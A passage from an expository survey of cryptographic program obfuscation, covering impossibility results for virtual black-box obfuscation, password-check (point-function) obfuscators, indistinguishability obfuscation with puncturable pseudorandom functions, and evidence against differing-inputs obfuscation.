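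The attacker can get around this by disguising the queries. Suppose the attacker could replace the two encrypted bits with fresh random encryptions of the same bits before each call to Hom. The arrangement of the gates would then affect the query only through the two hidden bits and the truth table. These have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 possible combinations, so each answer would be wrong with probability at most 64ε, even if the obfuscator could steer the attack to the worst combination. If the C half has a million gates and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of any wrong answer would be under 1%.

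The attacker needs a way to get fresh encryptions without also being able to decrypt, so the caller must not be able to choose the random string r that Hom uses to encrypt its answer. An encryption of b is the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b). A caller who could choose r could give Hom the truth table that always outputs 0, reuse the r from that pair, get f_K(r) back, and compare it with f_K(r) ⊕ b to find b.

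Barak and colleagues instead let the caller supply a string, which Hom passes through a keyed permutation before using it. A pseudorandom function computes the permutation's key from the rest of the query. The permutation keeps a uniformly random string uniformly random, so a caller who picks the string at random gets a fresh encryption. But a caller who wants Hom to use a particular r doesn't know which string to supply.

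With this change, an efficient algorithm recovers the exact text of the original circuit from any ε-approximate implementation with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k), where p is a fixed polynomial. The theorem again assumes only that one-way functions exist.

The impossibility result doesn't cover programs that are right on most inputs and always wrong on the rest. An ε-approximate implementation with ε = 10⁻⁴ agrees with the original on at least 99% of inputs, with probability at least 99%. But a program that agrees on 99% of inputs could be wrong on the same 1% every time, and the attack might need an answer from that 1%. Barak and colleagues did not know whether obfuscators with this looser accuracy exist.

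In 2013, Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth addressed programs that agree only on most inputs, with what they called robust unobfuscatable families. In *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015) showed that no VBB obfuscator can protect these families even if the obfuscator and the programs it produces can call a truly random function. The proof assumes that trapdoor permutations exist. These are one-way functions that rearrange the strings of a given length and that the holder of a secret can invert. General VBB obfuscation is possible, however, in idealised models where the function that everyone calls has suitable algebraic structure.

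### Simpler programs

The counterexample may work only because it allows programs of any complexity. TC0 is a more restricted class that also matters for neural networks. It contains the functions that can be computed by circuits with polynomially many gates and a depth that stays constant however long the input is. These circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

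Barak and colleagues found that their counterexample fits in TC0 with the right pseudorandom function. The C part only compares its input with a fixed string, which is easy in TC0. The D part consists almost entirely of encrypting and decrypting, which mainly requires computing a pseudorandom function. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold had already constructed pseudorandom functions in TC0 whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. So if factoring Blum integers is hard, TC0 contains unobfuscatable circuits.

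In general, the counterexample is about as complex as a pseudorandom function. A class of programs too simple to contain it is therefore also too simple for much of cryptography. The classes that remain are very weak, such as AC0, whose circuits have constant depth and no threshold gates. Barak and colleagues concluded that limiting the programs' computing power offers little hope, and that limiting their form or purpose might work better.

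### Signature and encryption schemes that give up their keys

The counterexample can also be hidden inside a useful program. Take any secure digital signature scheme, with signing key SK and signing procedure Sign. Pick a random circuit C from the unobfuscatable family, whose secret string γ looks random to anyone who can only query C. Barak and colleagues define a new scheme whose signature on a message m has three parts:

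Sign′(m) = (Sign(m), C(m), SK ⊕ γ).

The checking procedure looks only at the first part. Someone who can request signatures gets ordinary signatures, answers from C, and the key masked with γ. Since γ looks random to them, the masked key does too, and they are no closer to forging a signature. But any program that produces these signatures also computes C, so someone who holds such a program, however it has been rewritten, can recover C and γ and then unmask the key.

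The same paper gives similar constructions for private-key encryption, message authentication codes and pseudorandom functions, assuming in each case only that a secure scheme of that kind exists. Secure encryption is random, so the encryption program has to toss coins, but an attacker who holds the program can supply the coin tosses. For pseudorandom functions, the zeros that C outputs on most inputs would distinguish the function from a random one, so the construction replaces them with pseudorandom values.

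These schemes rule out Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler as a general method, because publishing their encryption code reveals the key, however confusing the code is. So no compiler can make the encryption code of every secure private-key scheme safe to publish. Public-key encryption remains possible, and the owner of any public-key scheme can safely publish its encryption procedure.

Barak and colleagues also ruled out a form of watermarking in which a vendor embeds an identifying message in each copy of a program. The message should be hard to remove without changing what the program does. But if the program belongs to the unobfuscatable family, a customer can reconstruct the vendor's original, unmarked code from any marked copy.

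These results answer part of the objection. The schemes meet the standard definitions of security, so meeting those definitions doesn't guarantee that a scheme's code is safe to obfuscate and publish. But no engineer would attach C(m) and a masked key to every signature, so the schemes in actual use could still be safe to obfuscate.

### Natural programs and side information

*On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2005) proves impossibility results for natural programs under a definition that gives the adversary extra information. The adversary receives the obfuscated program and a string z, called the auxiliary input. The simulator receives z and black-box access to the program. The obfuscation is secure if the code reveals nothing beyond what z and black-box access reveal.

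Their example shows why an owner would want this guarantee. Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her mail about travel. A month later she gives him another that decrypts only her mail about recruiting. Both programs contain the same key, so when Bob studies one, the other is auxiliary input, or extra information, that depends on that key. If the second program came from a colleague, Carol, and contained her own key, it would still be auxiliary input, but independent of Alice's key.

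The results apply to functions with what Goldwasser and Kalai call super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Roughly, this means that for any polynomial number of bits, there is a list of inputs on which the function's answers seem to contain at least that much randomness, even to someone who can query the function on all other inputs. All pseudorandom functions have this property. So do all secure encryption algorithms and randomised signature algorithms, if a secret pseudorandom function supplies their coin tosses.

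A pseudorandom function's answers are hard to compress. If the function has one-bit outputs, there are 2^(2,000,000) possible lists of answers to two million inputs. There are at most 2^(1,000,000) programs that are a million bits long, so hardly any of those lists can be reproduced by a program of that length. If the obfuscated function is a million bits long, someone who holds its code already has such a program for its answers. Someone with only black-box access can look up all two million answers, but if they could then write a million-bit program that reproduced them, they would have distinguished the function from a random one.

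The auxiliary input z turns this difference into a single bit. It is a program that contains the two million inputs, the correct answers and a secret bit b. Given the text of another program, z outputs b only if that program is at most a million bits long and answers all the inputs correctly. Bob gives z the obfuscated function and gets b. This is the trick that defeats two obfuscated programs, with z in place of D. Since z is separate from the function, it can have as many input wires as it needs.

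The simulator also receives z, however, so the proof works only if z hides b from someone without a short program to submit. That requires z itself to be obfuscated. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore proved that one of two things must be true:

- No obfuscator can protect the programs that release a secret bit only to someone who supplies a solution to a given problem, for any NP-complete type of problem.
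- No obfuscator can protect any class of functions with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

Both statements concern obfuscation with dependent auxiliary input. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. The theorem needs no unproven assumption, but it doesn't establish which statement holds. A companion theorem gives the same alternative for the decryption algorithm of any secure encryption scheme.

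In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) replaced this alternative with a definite result that assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for all circuits. iO is weaker than VBB. It guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscations of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. Under this assumption, VBB obfuscation with auxiliary input is impossible for every circuit family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, even if the owner picks the circuit at random.

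Two changes to z show why iO is enough. First, we replace the correct answers stored in z with random ones. The simulator can't detect this change, because the correct answers look random to it. Almost certainly, no million-bit program reproduces the random list, so z never releases b. Second, we change b from 0 to 1. Since z computes the same function either way, iO makes the two versions indistinguishable. The simulator therefore can't find b, but anyone with the obfuscated function can, so the existence of iO rules out a stronger form of obfuscation.

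Bitansky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about VBB without a separate auxiliary input. The usual definition lets each adversary have its own simulator, which only has to exist. A stricter definition requires one universal simulator that takes any adversary's code as input. If iO exists, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy meets the stricter definition, because an adversary can carry z inside its own code and the universal simulator then has to handle z again. Under the usual definition, a simulator built for one adversary might have helpful facts about z built in.

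For independent auxiliary input, Goldwasser and Kalai prove an unconditional result about what they call filter functions, which answer a query x only if the user also supplies a valid solution to the problem that x describes. For example, a program might sign a logical formula only for someone who supplies values that make it true. No obfuscator can protect such functions if the problem is NP-complete and the underlying function is a pseudorandom function, or a secure encryption or randomised signature algorithm of the kind described above. In their proof, the auxiliary input z is an obfuscated copy of a second filter function, chosen without reference to the first. Someone who holds both obfuscated programs can compute the second function at a point where someone with only z and black-box access to the first function cannot.

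These theorems concern programs that people would write, but the auxiliary input z is now the contrived part. A cipher fails in this way only if somebody has written a program designed to reward whoever holds the obfuscated cipher. None of the theorems gives a way to extract a standard cipher's key from the obfuscated cipher alone. Goldwasser and Kalai would answer that attackers usually have something else as well. An owner who relies on VBB without auxiliary input has no guarantee once a second obfuscated program is in circulation, as in Bob's case.

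### Hiding a password check

Some programs can be obfuscated. The best-studied are point functions, which output 1 on one secret string and 0 on everything else. A login program that accepts only one password computes such a function. An attacker who has the obfuscated program should learn no more than one who can only type in guesses. Obfuscation can't protect a four-digit PIN, because 10,000 guesses are enough to find it without looking at the code.

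In 2004 Benjamin Lynn, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai gave a simple solution in the model where everyone can call a truly random function R. The obfuscated program stores R(x). When someone types y, the program computes R(y) and compares it with R(x). R(x) is a random string unrelated to R's value at any other input, so it reveals nothing about x except to someone who tries x itself. Login systems that store a hash of each password work in much the same way.

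Replacing R with an ordinary function may not hide enough about the password. The output of a one-way function may still reveal the first bit of the password. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer random-looking one, guarantees nothing unless the password is random. In 1997, Ran Canetti found the first construction that doesn't need a random function. It relies on an unusually strong version of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption about discrete logarithms.

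*On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) constructs an obfuscator from a one-way permutation π. For a k-bit password x, the obfuscator picks 3k random k-bit strings, τ₁ to τ₃ₖ. It uses τ₁ to select some bits of x and records whether the number of 1s among them is odd. It then does the same with τ₂ and π(x), with τ₃ and π(π(x)), and so on. The obfuscated program contains the random strings and these 3k parity bits.

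For example, let k = 4 and x = 1011. If τ₁ = 0110, it selects the second and third bits of x, which are 0 and 1, so the first parity bit is 1. If π(x) = 0111 and τ₂ = 1100, the selected bits are again 0 and 1, so the second parity bit is also 1. Ten more parity bits follow. When someone types 1001, the program uses τ₁ to select 0 and 0, gets a parity of 0 instead of 1, and rejects the password.

A wrong password passes each of the 3k tests with probability one half, so it passes all of them with probability 2⁻³ᵏ. There are fewer than 2ᵏ wrong passwords, so the chance that any of them works is below 2⁻²ᵏ. For k = 128, this bound is 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the stored data take about 6 kilobytes.

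To prove that the program hides x, Wee builds a simulator for each adversary. A password is bad if the adversary behaves noticeably differently when given the stored data for that password than when given random bits. The simulator has a built-in list of all the bad passwords and queries the black box on each one. If the black box accepts one, that password is x, so the simulator can obfuscate the password check and run the adversary on the result. If the black box accepts none, x isn't bad, and the simulator runs the adversary on random bits.

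This works only if the list is short. If an adversary can tell the parity bits for a given password from random ones, one can use that adversary to predict parities of randomly selected bits, and then reconstruct the string from enough of these predictions. A long list would therefore give a circuit that inverts π on many inputs. Wee rules this out by assuming that, for some constant c, any circuit of size s can invert π on at most sᶜ of the 2ᵏ possible inputs.

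This is a very strong assumption, and Wee does not claim that it is reasonable. Ordinary one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time attacks, whereas π must resist almost everything short of trying all the inputs. But a similar assumption is unavoidable. No obfuscator for point functions could exist if an algorithm could decide whether a circuit ever outputs 1 in time that grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of input bits. Consider passwords that are all zeros after the first few bits, with just enough free bits that trying every combination takes more than polynomial time. A simulator could not find such a password by guessing, but the algorithm could determine from the obfuscated check whether the password starts with 1.

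The guarantee is also slightly weaker than VBB. The simulator may differ from the adversary by any fixed inverse polynomial, such as 1/k³, and a smaller difference may require a larger simulator. The general impossibility theorem holds for this weaker guarantee too, so point functions are a real exception. But they are an exception only when the adversary outputs one bit. Wee proved that if the simulator's output must be indistinguishable from the adversary's, only functions learnable from queries can be obfuscated, and point functions with long passwords cannot be learned that way.

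Weaker assumptions suffice if the password is unpredictable enough. Canetti, Daniele Micciancio and Omer Reingold, and later Yevgeniy Dodis and Adam Smith, needed only collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. Their guarantee holds on average over passwords drawn from a highly random distribution, so it may fail for particular passwords.

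Obfuscated point functions can also stay secure when an attacker has some side information, called auxiliary input. Goldwasser and Kalai proved that if the password is random, any point-function obfuscator that is secure without auxiliary input is also secure with auxiliary input that is independent of the password. A system can therefore publish obfuscated password checks for many users whose passwords are random and unrelated. Canetti's construction also stays secure when the auxiliary input depends on the password, but Goldwasser and Kalai think Wee's is unlikely to.

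### The counterexample taken apart

The program C from the impossibility proof is a point function, except that on input α it outputs the string β instead of a single 1. Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai's method can hide such a program. The hidden program stores β masked with further random bits, which it can recompute only from the password α. Wee's construction handles longer outputs in the same way, but its proof covers only outputs of at most about log k bits.

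The impossibility proof needs a longer β than that. Suppose β had 10 bits and α had 128. Someone with black-box access to D could submit 1,024 programs, each of which always outputs a different 10-bit string, and find β by seeing which one D accepts. They could then submit a program that outputs β only if the first bit of its input is 1, and learn the first bit of α from D's answer. After 128 such queries, one for each bit, they would know all of α, and so everything that D was meant to hide.

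Two papers from 2017, one by Daniel Wichs and Giorgos Zirdelis and the other by Rishab Goyal, Venkata Koppula and Brent Waters, removed the limit on the output for secrets chosen at random. They showed how to hide compute-and-compare programs. Such a program applies a function g, which can be any efficient computation, to its input and compares the result with a secret target. It outputs a message if they match and nothing useful otherwise. If the target looks random even to someone who knows g and the message, the obfuscated program hides g, the target and the message.

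Both constructions rely on the learning-with-errors assumption. It concerns many random linear equations in a secret list of numbers, modulo a fixed number, with a small random error added to each right-hand side. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these right-hand sides from random numbers. Many encryption schemes already rely on this assumption, which is much less extreme than Wee's.

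C is a compute-and-compare program in which g returns its input unchanged, the target is α, and the message is β. The original D, from the proof for two programs, is also a compute-and-compare program, with β as the target and 1 as the message. Each can therefore be hidden on its own when α and β are random, but they can't be hidden together, because anyone who holds both can run D on C. In Goldwasser and Kalai's terms, the obfuscated D is auxiliary input that depends on C.

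### Programs that almost always output zero

Point functions and compute-and-compare programs with random secrets are examples of evasive functions. A family of functions is evasive if, for any fixed input, a randomly chosen member outputs zero on that input, except with negligible probability. Someone with black-box access sees only zeros unless they already know something about the secret. This makes simulation easier, because the simulator doesn't have to reproduce informative answers. Wee's simulator, for instance, can use random bits whenever the password isn't on its list.

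A pseudorandom function returns a new random-looking value for each new input, and its obfuscated version must encode all of those values in a short program. The attacks with auxiliary input exploit this compression. An evasive function has almost no such values to encode.

Being evasive isn't enough to make a program safe to publish, though. The merged Turing machines C#D and Z#D are both evasive when α and β are random, because any fixed input gets a nonzero answer with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. No obfuscator can hide which of the two a program came from, so no obfuscator can hide every evasive Turing machine. The proof for circuits doesn't directly give the same result, because its redesigned D answers most queries with encrypted bits instead of zeros.

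## Indistinguishability obfuscation, the guarantee that survives

The impossibility theorem does not apply to point functions because they are so simple. An owner who wants one method for every circuit has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as iO, which hides only which of several equivalent programs the owner started from. Barak and colleagues proposed iO in the same paper in which they ruled out VBB obfuscation.

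An indistinguishability obfuscator O must preserve the function and keep the obfuscated circuit at most polynomially larger, as before. The third condition changes. For every efficient adversary A there must be a negligible function ε such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k).

The adversary gets obfuscated code in both experiments and tries to tell which circuit it came from. The definition uses no simulator or black box. The circuits must be the same size because O can enlarge a circuit only polynomially, so it could not make a small circuit look like an equivalent one that is exponentially larger. An owner who wants to compare circuits of different sizes can pad the smaller one with useless gates.

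Every VBB obfuscator meets this condition. A VBB simulator receives only the size k and the answers to its queries, which are the same for C₁ and C₂, so it outputs 1 with the same probability for both. The adversary's probability of outputting 1 is negligibly close to the simulator's for each circuit, so it differs only negligibly between the obfuscations of C₁ and C₂.

The converse fails, because iO doesn't protect a secret that every program for the function reveals. Its definition also directly covers only programs that compute the same function. If two programs contain different keys that affect their outputs, the definition doesn't guarantee that an adversary can't tell them apart.

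Barak writes that iO might at first seem to combine the "worst of both worlds", too weak to use and too hard to build. His example of the difficulty is again Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, a routine that tests it for a given even number computes the same function as one that answers "True" for every even number above 2. An iO obfuscator would then have to make the two routines look alike, although nobody knows whether they are equivalent.

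### A perfect obfuscator that is far too slow

The impossibility proof for VBB rules out even obfuscators with unlimited running time. No proof of that kind can rule out iO, because an obfuscator with unlimited time can achieve it easily. Given a circuit C, it goes through all circuits of size |C| in dictionary order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. Two equivalent circuits of the same size produce the same text, so the adversary cannot tell them apart and ε is zero.

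Barak and colleagues drew only "very slight" hope from this observation, because the search takes exponential time. If a circuit has 100 gates, and each gate is one of three types and can take its inputs from any of about 100 wires, there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ circuits to search.

The search would be fast if P = NP, meaning that an efficient algorithm could solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Such an algorithm could decide whether two circuits differ, because an input on which they differ is easy to check, so it could recognise the circuits equivalent to C. It could then decide whether any equivalent circuit of the right size has a text that begins with a given string of bits. Running this test once for each bit would produce the first equivalent circuit in dictionary order.

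If P = NP, efficient iO would exist but one-way functions would not, and nearly all of modern cryptography would fail, so iO alone cannot be enough to build encryption. A VBB obfuscator yields a one-way function because it has to hide the bit b in the password check C_{α,b}. That argument doesn't carry over to iO, because changing b changes the function. Cryptographers therefore usually assume that both iO and one-way functions exist.

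The extra assumption is mild. Let Z be a circuit of size k that always outputs 0, and let f(r) = O(Z; r), where r is the obfuscator's coin tosses. Anyone who could invert f could test whether a circuit C of size k ever outputs 1 by obfuscating C and trying to invert f on the result. If C always outputs 0, then O(C) is indistinguishable from O(Z), so the inversion succeeds about as often as it does for Z. If C outputs 1 somewhere, no r can produce O(C), because O(C) and Z compute different functions. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. So, apart from some technicalities about randomised algorithms and input lengths, efficient iO gives one-way functions unless NP-complete problems are easy.

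### Why no rival can do better

iO is defined only for pairs of equivalent programs, but Barak and colleagues proved a result that covers all programs. If the owner adds enough padding first, an efficient iO obfuscator makes any two circuits nearly as hard to tell apart as any other obfuscator could.

Let O be an efficient iO obfuscator. Let O′ be any other method that preserves each circuit's function and turns every circuit of size k into one of size q(k), for a fixed polynomial q. O′ may be slow, and it may be a method nobody has discovered yet. The proof has three steps.

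1. Pad the circuit C with useless gates until it has size q(k). Call the result Pad(C).
2. Pad(C) and O′(C) have the same size and compute the same function. By iO, no efficient adversary can distinguish O(Pad(C)) from O(O′(C)).
3. Anyone who holds O′(C) can produce O(O′(C)) by running O on it.

So whatever an adversary can work out from O(Pad(C)), they could also have worked out from the rival's program O′(C).

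To state this for two circuits C₁ and C₂ of size k, which may compute different functions, take any adversary A. Let A′ be the adversary that first applies O to the program it receives and then runs A on the result. Then

|Pr[A(O(Pad(C₁))) = 1] − Pr[A(O(Pad(C₂))) = 1]|
≤ |Pr[A′(O′(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A′(O′(C₂)) = 1]| + ε(k).

Replacing O(Pad(C₁)) with O(O′(C₁)), or O(Pad(C₂)) with O(O′(C₂)), changes the probability that A outputs 1 by a negligible amount. The term ε(k) covers both changes.

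This result extends positive findings about VBB to iO. If Wee's assumption about one-way permutations holds, Wee's obfuscator hides a password check, and an iO obfuscator applied to a sufficiently padded password check must hide it with the same guarantee. The owner doesn't have to run Wee's obfuscator or know how it works, but must pad the program to at least the size of Wee's version, because step 2 fails if the two circuits have different sizes.

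Step 3 fails if O is inefficient, and O can then reveal more than necessary. For example, suppose the dictionary-order method is applied to the password check C_{α,b}. If b is 0, the circuit always outputs 0, so the method produces the same text whatever the password is. Anyone who knows that text will recognise it and learn b. The method satisfies iO perfectly, but it reveals b, which a VBB obfuscator for password checks would have hidden.

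In *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007), Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum made this property a separate definition. Suppose an efficient algorithm L takes O(C₁) as input and outputs some information about it. Best-possible obfuscation requires an efficient simulator S that, given any other circuit C₂ of the same size that computes the same function, produces output indistinguishable from L's. Because S gets a whole program, while a VBB simulator gets only black-box access, the obfuscated program may leak things that black-box access wouldn't, provided that every other program of that size for the same function leaks them too.

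This definition is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators. If O satisfies iO, then S can obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. Conversely, let L print the program it receives. Then O(C₁) and O(C₂) are both indistinguishable from the output of S on C₂, and so from each other.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also considered a statistical version of the guarantee, which would hold against adversaries with unlimited running time. For two equivalent circuits of the same size, O would have to produce nearly the same probability distribution over texts. The dictionary-order method does this, but an efficient obfuscator almost certainly cannot. They proved that if one could, even just for 3-CNF formulas (ANDs of clauses that each OR together three variables or their negations), the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a tower of complexity classes built on NP, and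 most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse.

The collapse would follow because such an obfuscator would make it too easy to prove that a formula is never true. Suppose we obfuscate a formula and an equal-sized one that is always false. If the first formula is also never true, the two obfuscations have nearly the same distribution. If it is sometimes true, no program can be an output of both, because obfuscation preserves each formula's function. Short interactive proofs can show which case holds, so they could prove that a formula is never true. The existence of such proofs for all never-true formulas would cause the collapse. Efficient iO for general programs must therefore depend on limits to the adversary's computing power.

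### Two sorting routines and a program that can't be saved

Suppose a program sorts 16 numbers by comparing pairs in a fixed order and swapping any pair in the wrong order. Bubble sort takes 120 comparisons. A less obvious method, published by Kenneth Batcher in 1968, takes 63. Both give the same output on every input. If the program's owner pads Batcher's circuit to the size of the bubble sort circuit and obfuscates it, nobody can efficiently tell which method the owner used. A reader could make an indistinguishable program by obfuscating a textbook bubble sort, so the owner's program reveals nothing about the method.

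If the secret is a more efficient algorithm, this protection requires giving up the gain in efficiency. An owner who has found a sorting circuit smaller than any in the literature must pad it to the size of a known circuit before this argument applies. Without padding, the circuit might still be well hidden, but there would be no known circuit of the same size to compare it with.

The same reasoning applies to the credit card number in a comment. Deleting the comment, or replacing it with padding, gives an equivalent program without the number, so iO hides the number. For the same reason, an iO obfuscator can remove a watermark that doesn't affect a program's outputs.

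iO does nothing for a program C from the unobfuscatable family, because O(C), like every equivalent program, gives up the exact text of C. The definition is never violated, because no two members of the family compute the same function. If they did, the recovery algorithm would have to output two different texts for one program. iO does hide how somebody has rewritten C, but since every rewritten version gives up C and its secret string γ, this is no help to the owner. For the same reason, the specially built signature scheme still reveals its signing key.

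### A key that the program can do without

Indistinguishability obfuscation is most useful for a program that contains a key but has an equivalent program that doesn't. For example, let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 random bits into 256 random-looking bits. Consider a program that contains a 256-bit string y and a key K. On input r, it outputs K if G(r) = y, and zeros otherwise.

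Suppose y is truly random. G has at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, so the chance that y is one of them is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If y is not one of them, the program outputs zeros on every input, and so does a program of the same size that doesn't contain K. Nobody can efficiently tell the obfuscations of these two programs apart, so the obfuscated program hides K.

Barak raises the obvious objection to such arguments, which is that an owner who knows of an equivalent program without the key could publish that program instead.

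The owner publishes a different program, in which the key does matter, and the program without the key appears only in the proof. The owner picks a random r, sets y = G(r), and gives r to a friend. The friend can run the program on r and get K, so every equivalent program must also be able to produce K. But nobody else can tell G(r) from a truly random string. An adversary who could learn nothing about K when y was random still learns nothing when y = G(r), because otherwise we could use that adversary to distinguish G's outputs from random strings.

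### Puncturing

Amit Sahai and Brent Waters developed this kind of argument into a general technique in *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2014). In one construction, they carry out Diffie and Hellman's plan to publish an obfuscated encryption program. The plan cannot work for every cipher, but they could choose one for which it does.

The obvious choice, the cipher from the impossibility proof, fails however well the owner obfuscates the program. It uses a pseudorandom function F_K and a random string r to encrypt a message m as (r, F_K(r) ⊕ m), so an eavesdropper can read r from an encrypted message, run the public program on r and a message of all zeros, and get F_K(r).

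Sahai and Waters avoid this by passing r through the generator G first. Their program computes y = G(r) and outputs

(y, F_K(y) ⊕ m).

The owner, who has K, recomputes F_K(y) and recovers m. An eavesdropper sees y but not r, so they cannot make the program evaluate F_K at y.

Proving that iO protects this program requires a puncturable pseudorandom function. From the key K and an input y\*, one can make a punctured key K{y\*} that computes F_K correctly on every input except y\*. Even someone who holds the punctured key cannot distinguish F_K(y\*) from a random string.

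A standard construction of pseudorandom functions, due to Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, already has this property. It uses a binary tree with K at the root. A generator that doubles the length of its input turns the string at each node into two strings, one for each branch below it. The bits of the function's input determine which branch to take at each level, and the string at the end of the path is the function's output.

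The key punctured at the three-bit input 101 consists of the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The string at node 0 gives the outputs for the four inputs that begin with 0, the string at node 11 gives the outputs for 110 and 111, and the string at node 100 is the output for 100. Together they cover every input except 101. For a 256-bit input, the punctured key consists of 256 strings, one for each level. If each is 128 bits long, they take up 4 kilobytes.

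Suppose an adversary holds the obfuscated encryption program and an encryption of one of two messages, and tries to work out which. The encrypted message is (y\*, F_K(y\*) ⊕ m), with y\* = G(r\*). We change what the adversary receives in three steps, none of which they can detect.

1. Replace y\* with a truly random 256-bit string. The adversary doesn't know r\*, so the security of G hides the change. Now y\* is almost certainly not an output of G.
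2. Replace K in the program with the punctured key K{y\*}. The program evaluates F_K only at outputs of G, so it never needs the value at y\*, and it still computes the same function. iO therefore hides the change, if the owner has padded the original program to leave room for the longer key.
3. Replace F_K(y\*) in the encrypted message with a random string. The adversary now has only the punctured key, inside the program, so they can't detect this either.

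After the third step, a random string that appears nowhere else masks the message, so the adversary can only guess which message it is. Since they could not detect any of the changes, they can do only negligibly better than guessing with the real program and encrypted message.

The owner never publishes a punctured program, and could not know where to puncture one, because people will choose the encrypted messages later. A proof can use a different punctured program for each message the adversary might attack. This is why iO can protect a program that needs its key for almost everything it does.

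Few cryptographers worked on iO before 2013, because nobody had a candidate construction and there seemed to be little use for it. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) published the first candidate for general circuits. They also used it to build functional encryption, in which a key for a circuit C lets its holder compute C(x) from an encryption of x but learn nothing else about x. Functional encryption achieves what Barak wanted from his email program, though less directly than obfuscating the program would. Later papers recovered many, but not all, of the other applications of VBB obfuscation. Barak describes iO together with one-way functions as a "hub" from which cryptographers can derive most of their other tools.

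### Programs that differ on inputs nobody can find

Puncturing takes effort because every change to the program must leave its function unchanged. Proofs would be easier if we could also swap two programs that differ only on inputs nobody can find. For example, one program might always output 0, while another outputs 1 only when given a message with a valid signature. iO's guarantee doesn't directly cover this pair because the programs compute different functions, even though nobody without the signing key can find an input on which they differ.

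Barak and colleagues defined a stronger notion for such cases, called differing-inputs obfuscation, or diO. It requires that if an efficient adversary can tell the obfuscations of two programs apart, then someone with the two original programs can efficiently find an input on which their outputs differ. iO is a special case, since two equivalent programs have no such input. *On Extractability (a.k.a. Differing-Inputs) Obfuscation* (Boyle, Chung and Pass, 2013) developed the notion further and proposed candidate constructions.

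Boyle and colleagues also showed that iO already gives this guarantee if the two programs differ on only polynomially many inputs. Suppose, for simplicity, that C₀ and C₁ take 64-bit inputs and differ only on x\*, and that an adversary can tell their obfuscations apart. For any threshold t, we can build a hybrid circuit that behaves like C₁ on inputs below t and like C₀ on all others. If t is at most x\*, the hybrid computes the same function as C₀, and if t is larger, it computes the same function as C₁. By iO, the adversary's behaviour can change noticeably only when t passes x\*. We can therefore find x\* with 64 rounds of binary search over t, obfuscating a hybrid and observing the adversary in each round. With exponentially many differing inputs, the adversary's behaviour might change by a tiny amount at each one, and the search could find nothing.

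Most uses of diO also need it to hold when the adversary has auxiliary input. If it is hard to find an input on which the two programs differ, even given both programs and the auxiliary input, then the obfuscated programs must be hard to tell apart given that same auxiliary input. *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2014) gives evidence that no obfuscator can do this for all programs and all auxiliary inputs.

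Their counterexample uses a signature scheme and two programs, C₀ and C₁, that each take a message and a signature. C₀ always outputs 0, while C₁ outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 otherwise. Finding an input on which they differ therefore means finding a valid signature.

The auxiliary input is an obfuscated copy of a third program, C\*, which contains the signing key. C\* takes the text of a circuit as input, computes a short hash of it, and signs the hash. It then runs the circuit on the hash and the signature, and outputs the single bit the circuit returns. An adversary who has an obfuscated copy of C₀ or C₁ can give the copy's text to C\*. The copy receives a valid signature, so C\* outputs 0 if the copy came from C₀ and 1 if it came from C₁, and the adversary can always tell which it has. As in Goldwasser and Kalai's proof, the auxiliary input is a program that gives useful information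 to anyone who can supply the obfuscated code.

This refutes diO only if the obfuscated C\* doesn't also help the adversary find a valid signature. Black-box access to C\* doesn't help, because each query reveals one bit about the signature on one hash, and the adversary would have to find two circuits with the same hash to learn a second bit about the same signature. Garg and colleagues prove this by using any successful adversary to forge signatures. The forger uses a signing service to answer all but one of the adversary's queries, and guesses which query to leave out and its one-bit answer. If the adversary makes 1,000 queries and finds a valid signature with probability 1/10, the forger succeeds with probability about 1/20,000, whereas a secure signature scheme allows only a negligible probability.

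They had no proof that any obfuscation of C\* hides as much as black-box access does, so they conjectured that, for some signature scheme, hash function and obfuscator, nobody can efficiently find a valid signature from the obfuscated C\*. If the conjecture is true, general diO with auxiliary input does not exist.

Garg and colleagues could not prove which of the two is false, but they found the conjecture easier to believe. Once the signature scheme, hash function and obfuscator are fixed, anyone can test a claimed attack on the conjecture by checking whether it produces valid signatures. No such test exists for an attack on diO. Their own attack works only if finding a differing input is hard, and proving that would require proving the conjecture.

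The known attacks on obfuscation also don't seem to work on C\*. The attack of Barak and colleagues needs a special input that makes the program release more than usual, but C\* treats all circuits alike. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that C\* looks suspicious because it runs its input as a circuit, so an adversary could submit a circuit built from C\*'s own code. But even that circuit would return only one bit about a signature. The attacks with auxiliary input need a program that reveals something to whoever holds the obfuscated code, but the only auxiliary input here is the public key of an ordinary signature scheme.

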